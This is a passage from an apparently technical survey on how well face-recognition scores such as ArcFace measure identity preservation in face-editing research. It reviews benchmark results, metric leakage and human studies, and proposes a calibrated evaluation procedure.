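Impersonation studies therefore need to compare the edited face with both the source and the target, but most of the attacks on face recognisers described earlier report only the comparison with the target. A human test could show people the edited face beside photographs of the source, the target and a few similar-looking strangers, and let them answer "none of these". How often they pick a stranger would show how much they are guessing when they match the face to the source or target.

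### A test against human judgement

In *FED-Bench*, a benchmark for edits to facial expressions, such as making an angry face happy, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often identity scores agree with people. They randomly sampled 2,760 pairs of edited pictures, each pair made by two editing models from the same photograph and instruction. Three annotators chose the better picture in each pair, judging identity preservation, the size of the expression change and overall quality. Xue and colleagues then counted how often each automatic measure ranked the majority's choice first.

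The table gives the results for identity, with every measure computed on the face region. Guessing would agree with people 50% of the time.

| Measure | Agreement with people on identity |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | 66.1% |
| DINO, a general image network | 66.0% |
| LPIPS | 65.3% |
| Pixel distance | 64.5% |
| CLIP, comparing two images | 63.8% |
| CLIP, comparing image and text | 54.2% |

The measure that compares a picture with a written description scored lowest, and it was never likely to work for identity. The measures that compare two pictures all scored between 64% and 66%. ArcFace, a network trained specifically to tell people apart, came first, but it beat DINO by at most three pairs in 2,760 and plain pixel distance by only 1.6 points. One likely reason the scores are so close is that annotators often preferred the picture that had changed less, which all of these measures reward.

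The 66% agreement is better than it looks because the annotators make mistakes too. If each of the three independently picked the truly better picture 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time, so even a perfect measure would agree with the vote on only 84% of pairs. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so the actual maximum is unknown.

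Xue and colleagues take the result as support for using ArcFace as the identity part of their own score. The result only weakly supports preferring ArcFace to the alternatives, and it doesn't test the usual check of whether identity survived an edit. Annotators chose the better of two edits but did not say whether either picture still showed the original person. Both pictures in a pair may have kept the identity, or neither. A recogniser could be poor at ranking two good likenesses and still be good at telling a person from a stranger.

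Expression edits move the mouth, eyes and cheeks but should leave the shape of the face unchanged. Ageing and gender edits change much more. Agreement on these edits could be higher, because the differences are easier to see, or lower, because recognisers and people may react differently to wrinkles and jawlines. The source pictures were stills from films, so some annotators may have recognised the actors.

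The same benchmark shows that an editor can get a high identity score by changing the face very little. With simple instructions, FLUX-Kontext-Dev had the highest ArcFace score of the 18 models that Xue and colleagues tested, 0.86, but it changed the face only 35% as much as the reference edit did. An AI model rated the quality of FLUX-Kontext-Fill's pictures as excellent, but their ArcFace score was 0.11, so they probably showed a different person.

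To penalise edits that barely happen, they divide the change an editor made to the face by the change in the reference picture, both measured with LPIPS. The ratio r then enters the total score through the factor

exp(−(r − 1)² / (2 × 0.5²))

This factor equals 1 when the edit is as large as the reference, and falls if it is smaller or larger. At FLUX-Kontext-Dev's average ratio of 0.35, the factor is 0.43, so the model loses more than half of its score. The combined score agreed with people on overall quality in 77% of comparisons, compared with 68.5% for the best single measure. The references are pictures edited by Google's Nano Banana and ranked for selection partly by ArcFace score, so they are not an independent standard for identity.

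### What recognisers learn to ignore

Recognisers disagree with people partly because of how they learn. A network such as ArcFace learns to group together photographs of the same person that differ in pose, lighting and expression, some of them taken years apart. It does this by finding features that stay the same across the photographs and discarding those that vary. This invariance lets a phone recognise its owner in bad light.

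Learning to discard a feature is less useful in a judge model, because edits to that feature then leave the score almost unchanged. In the expression benchmark, ArcFace agreed with people at only about chance level on which edit had changed the expression by the right amount. A recogniser should ignore expression, so this is not a fault in ArcFace.

Identity scores can mislead when a recogniser ignores something that people use to identify a face. *MYSTIQUE* lists several known limits of these scores. They respond little to face shape, and an image can score well even if its mouth and lower face differ from the person's. They can also miss fine detail, because training makes recognisers tolerant of poor image quality.

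Face-recognition scores react to hairstyle and hair colour, so changing the hair colour can lower the score even when nobody doubts who the person is. Changing the jaw can make the face look like somebody else while the score stays high. Ageing edits are likely to cause both errors because they change hair and face shape together. A recogniser that has learned to tolerate some ageing may also accept bone changes that no real person would undergo between thirty and sixty.

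### Training on the score

An identity score is less informative when the generator was trained to raise it. Li and colleagues, who developed the restoration method, tested this. Their training objective includes a term that compares the restored face with the undamaged photograph using image features from a CLIP network. In one experiment, they replaced that network with ArcFace.

| Measured against the undamaged photograph, unless stated | CLIP term | ArcFace term |
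|---|---|---|
| ArcFace distance (lower is better) | 42.45 | 38.42 |
| Error in the position of facial landmarks (lower is better) | 2.750 | 2.895 |
| PSNR, similarity of pixels (higher is better) | 26.26 | 25.92 |
| DISTS, perceived difference (lower is better) | 0.1795 | 0.1858 |
| NIQE, naturalness without a reference (lower is better) | 4.716 | 5.184 |

The ArcFace measure improved and the other four got worse. Li and colleagues call this metric leakage, because the training optimised the same embedding that the evaluation uses. They attribute the lower image quality to ArcFace's invariance to lighting and texture, which means the training does not penalise the generator for restoring them badly.

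The restored faces may have become somewhat more recognisable as their ArcFace score improved, but no people judged them. The landmark error, which is the closest thing to independent evidence about the shape of the face, rose. Similarly, GFPGAN, an older restoration tool trained with an ArcFace term, had the best verification rate in the comparison, 95.3% against 91.8% for the paper's own method, but its landmark error was about one and a half times as large.

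The experiment concerns restoration, but attribute edits face the same risk. An attack can fool its target model while a penalty keeps the judge model's score high. A high score then shows that the penalty worked, and only a recogniser not used in training can add evidence about whether the person's identity survived.

### Scoring above a real photograph

*MYSTIQUE* found that a generated face can score higher than the person's own photograph. It gave each face-transfer tool up to 24 photographs of each person and scored the results against 24 others. With ArcFace, the face-swapping tool InSwapper averaged 0.715, compared with 0.677 for a real photograph.

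A score above that of a real photograph does not mean that the picture looks more like the person than a photograph does. A simple model explains how it can happen. Suppose each photograph's embedding e consists of a part c that is common to all photographs of the person and a part n that comes from that day's pose and lighting:

e = √r · c + √(1 − r) · n

If c and n are perpendicular and have length 1, and n is unrelated from one photograph to the next, two photographs of the person score r on average, which is 0.677 here. A picture whose embedding was exactly c would score √0.677 ≈ 0.82 against any photograph of the person, because it would have no n component.

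InSwapper receives the average of the 24 ArcFace embeddings, in which the peculiarities of individual photographs largely cancel out, so its target is close to c. When given only one photograph, it scored 0.606, lower than a real photograph. This fits the explanation, although the model behind it is too simple to predict the exact scores.

The tool developed in *MYSTIQUE* scored lower than InSwapper on the recogniser, at only 0.601, but human raters judged its result to be more like the person in 98% of 210 comparisons. On computer-rendered faces, whose true shape is known, InSwapper's jawlines were nearly as far from the correct shape as those of the faces being replaced (0.116 against 0.128), while the *MYSTIQUE* tool's were closer (0.083).

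OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 0.414, well below the newer tool's 0.601, but raters chose GPT-Image's result as the better likeness in 62.6% of 211 trials. Realism may have influenced them. They found GPT-Image's picture more realistic in 85% of these trials, and over the whole study they picked the same image for realism and likeness 87% of the time.

The researchers ran this user study on their own tool, and the raters were not very consistent. Two raters chose the same picture 82.0% of the time, but they would have agreed 72.6% of the time by chance, because most answers favoured the same tool. Agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.820 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) = 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. The 98% result is too lopsided to be explained by this much noise, but the 62.6% result is much less certain.

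### Grading small edits

A judge model that can detect when a picture shows the wrong person may still be unable to tell a good small edit from a bad one. In Agarwal and Bhrany's nose-surgery experiments, the tool repaints only the area around the nose and copies every other pixel from the patient's photograph, so the identity score mainly measures the copying. Pictures from an earlier system by Agarwal scored 0.509 when the system pasted the original pixels back around the surgical area, and 0.023 when it did not.

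The researchers had 211 pairs of real photographs from before and after surgery, so they could compare each edited picture with the actual outcome.

| Picture compared with the photograph taken after surgery | Mean ArcFace score |
|---|---|
| Unedited photograph from before surgery | 0.711 |
| The researchers' tool | 0.662 |
| ICEdit | 0.573 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 0.469 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.417 |

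The unchanged photograph would have scored higher than the output of any of the four editors. Agarwal and Bhrany conclude that a full-face score is poorly suited to such small changes, because ArcFace was trained to compare faces across much larger ones. It is also possible that the editors drew the wrong noses. Even then, the score would not be much use for improving them, because it would still rate the unchanged photograph highest.

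One edited picture scored 0.858 for face-recognition similarity to its source, although the nose had changed in almost none of the intended ways and was rated 0.004 out of 1 for direction. Another picture scored 0.692, and its nose had changed in exactly the right direction but by far too little. Both passed the 0.65 threshold.

Agarwal and Bhrany therefore use ArcFace only as a pass-or-fail identity check and grade the nose with separate measures. This is sensible, but they did not test whether the check rejects pictures of the wrong person, and a tool that copies most of the face will seldom produce such pictures. The check would matter much more for an age edit, which can change the whole face.

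### The case for the scores

Identity scores are quick enough to compute for every picture. The user study in *MYSTIQUE* collected 2,983 answers about likeness at a median of 66 to 79 seconds per trial, or about 60 hours of work. A recogniser can score the same pictures in minutes, and researchers can rerun it whenever they change the generator. Others can also get the same numbers with the same recogniser, whereas a new group of raters would give different answers.

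The scores also reliably detect large failures. When Anand and colleagues removed the identity-guidance component from their video editor, the share of searches that ranked the original first fell from 96% to about a third with all three recognisers. The drop was large enough to show, without a user study, that the component mattered.

The strongest argument for face-recognition scores is that they can be calibrated on real photographs. Testers know who appears in these photographs, so they can measure how often a recogniser confuses two people or fails to match two images of the same person. *MYSTIQUE* showed a wide gap between the scores of same-person and different-person pairs of real photographs. Human observers who compare strangers are not calibrated in advance unless a study tests them too.

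However, calibration on real strangers does not fully carry over to edited pictures. To create training data, the researchers asked an image generator to replace the person in a photograph with someone of a different sex, age and bone structure, while keeping the pose, lighting and skin tone. They specified that no recognition system should be able to match the new person with the original. In a sample of 500, the edited pictures had an average similarity score of 0.39 with their source photographs, compared with 0.01 for real strangers.

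That average, near 0.39, would pass the 0.35 limit used for surgery patients. It almost equals the score of the professional headshots in the PRIVATEEDIT study, which raters considered faithful to the person. Although the two studies used different photographs, edits meant to replace the person and edits meant to keep them both scored near 0.39. A false match rate measured on strangers therefore understates how often a recogniser will accept a new face that a generator made by editing an old one.

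### What a sound check contains

Identity should be scored by a face recogniser that the attack did not target or use in its search, and that was not used to train the generator or filter its training data. Using more than one recogniser helps, provided the study reports their scores separately. The recogniser's training photographs matter too. The FaceNet model in *MYSTIQUE* had been trained on the collection from which the 240 test people came. With that model, InSwapper scored 0.706 and no longer beat a real photograph, which scored 0.736.

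The study should report the same recogniser's scores for real pairs of photographs, some showing one person and some showing different people. For age edits, the same-person photographs should be as many years apart as the edit spans. Near-duplicates would make the baseline too high, so *MYSTIQUE* excluded photographs that scored 0.90 or more against one given to the tools, relaxing this limit only where too few remained. For edited faces, it would also be useful to include two controls, one that passes the photograph through the generator without requesting a change and one that asks the generator to turn the source into somebody else.

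Researchers should set a separate threshold for each recogniser based on a false match rate, and report both the threshold and the rate. They should also report how often real same-person pairs fail at that threshold, so that readers can subtract this baseline from the failure rate among edited pairs. A plot of all the scores would show whether a result depends on the exact threshold, as it did for method A.

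People should compare a sample of edited faces with the originals and judge whether each pair shows the same person. The sample has to include both pairs that the recogniser matched and pairs that it rejected, because errors occur in both groups. It should also include real pairs, as Liang and colleagues suggested, to show how often the people are wrong.

The answers to the real pairs can also correct the result. Let s be the share of real same-person pairs that people call "same", and f the share of real different-person pairs that they call "same". If they call a share q of the edited pairs "same", the estimated share that really kept the person's identity is

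p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the dodging example, a second recogniser rejected 400 edited faces. Suppose people judge 100 of these and answer "same" for 55, while on real pairs s is 0.85 and f is 0.10. Then p is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.60, so the recogniser wrongly rejected about 240 of the 400 faces. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 220.

The formula assumes that people make the same mistakes on edited faces as on real ones, which is more plausible if the real pairs differ in age, pose and lighting about as much as the edited pairs do. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for q is about 10 points either way, and dividing by 0.75 widens it to 13, so between 47% and 73% of the rejected faces may have kept their identity. Judging all 400 would remove this sampling error, but not the uncertainty in s and f.
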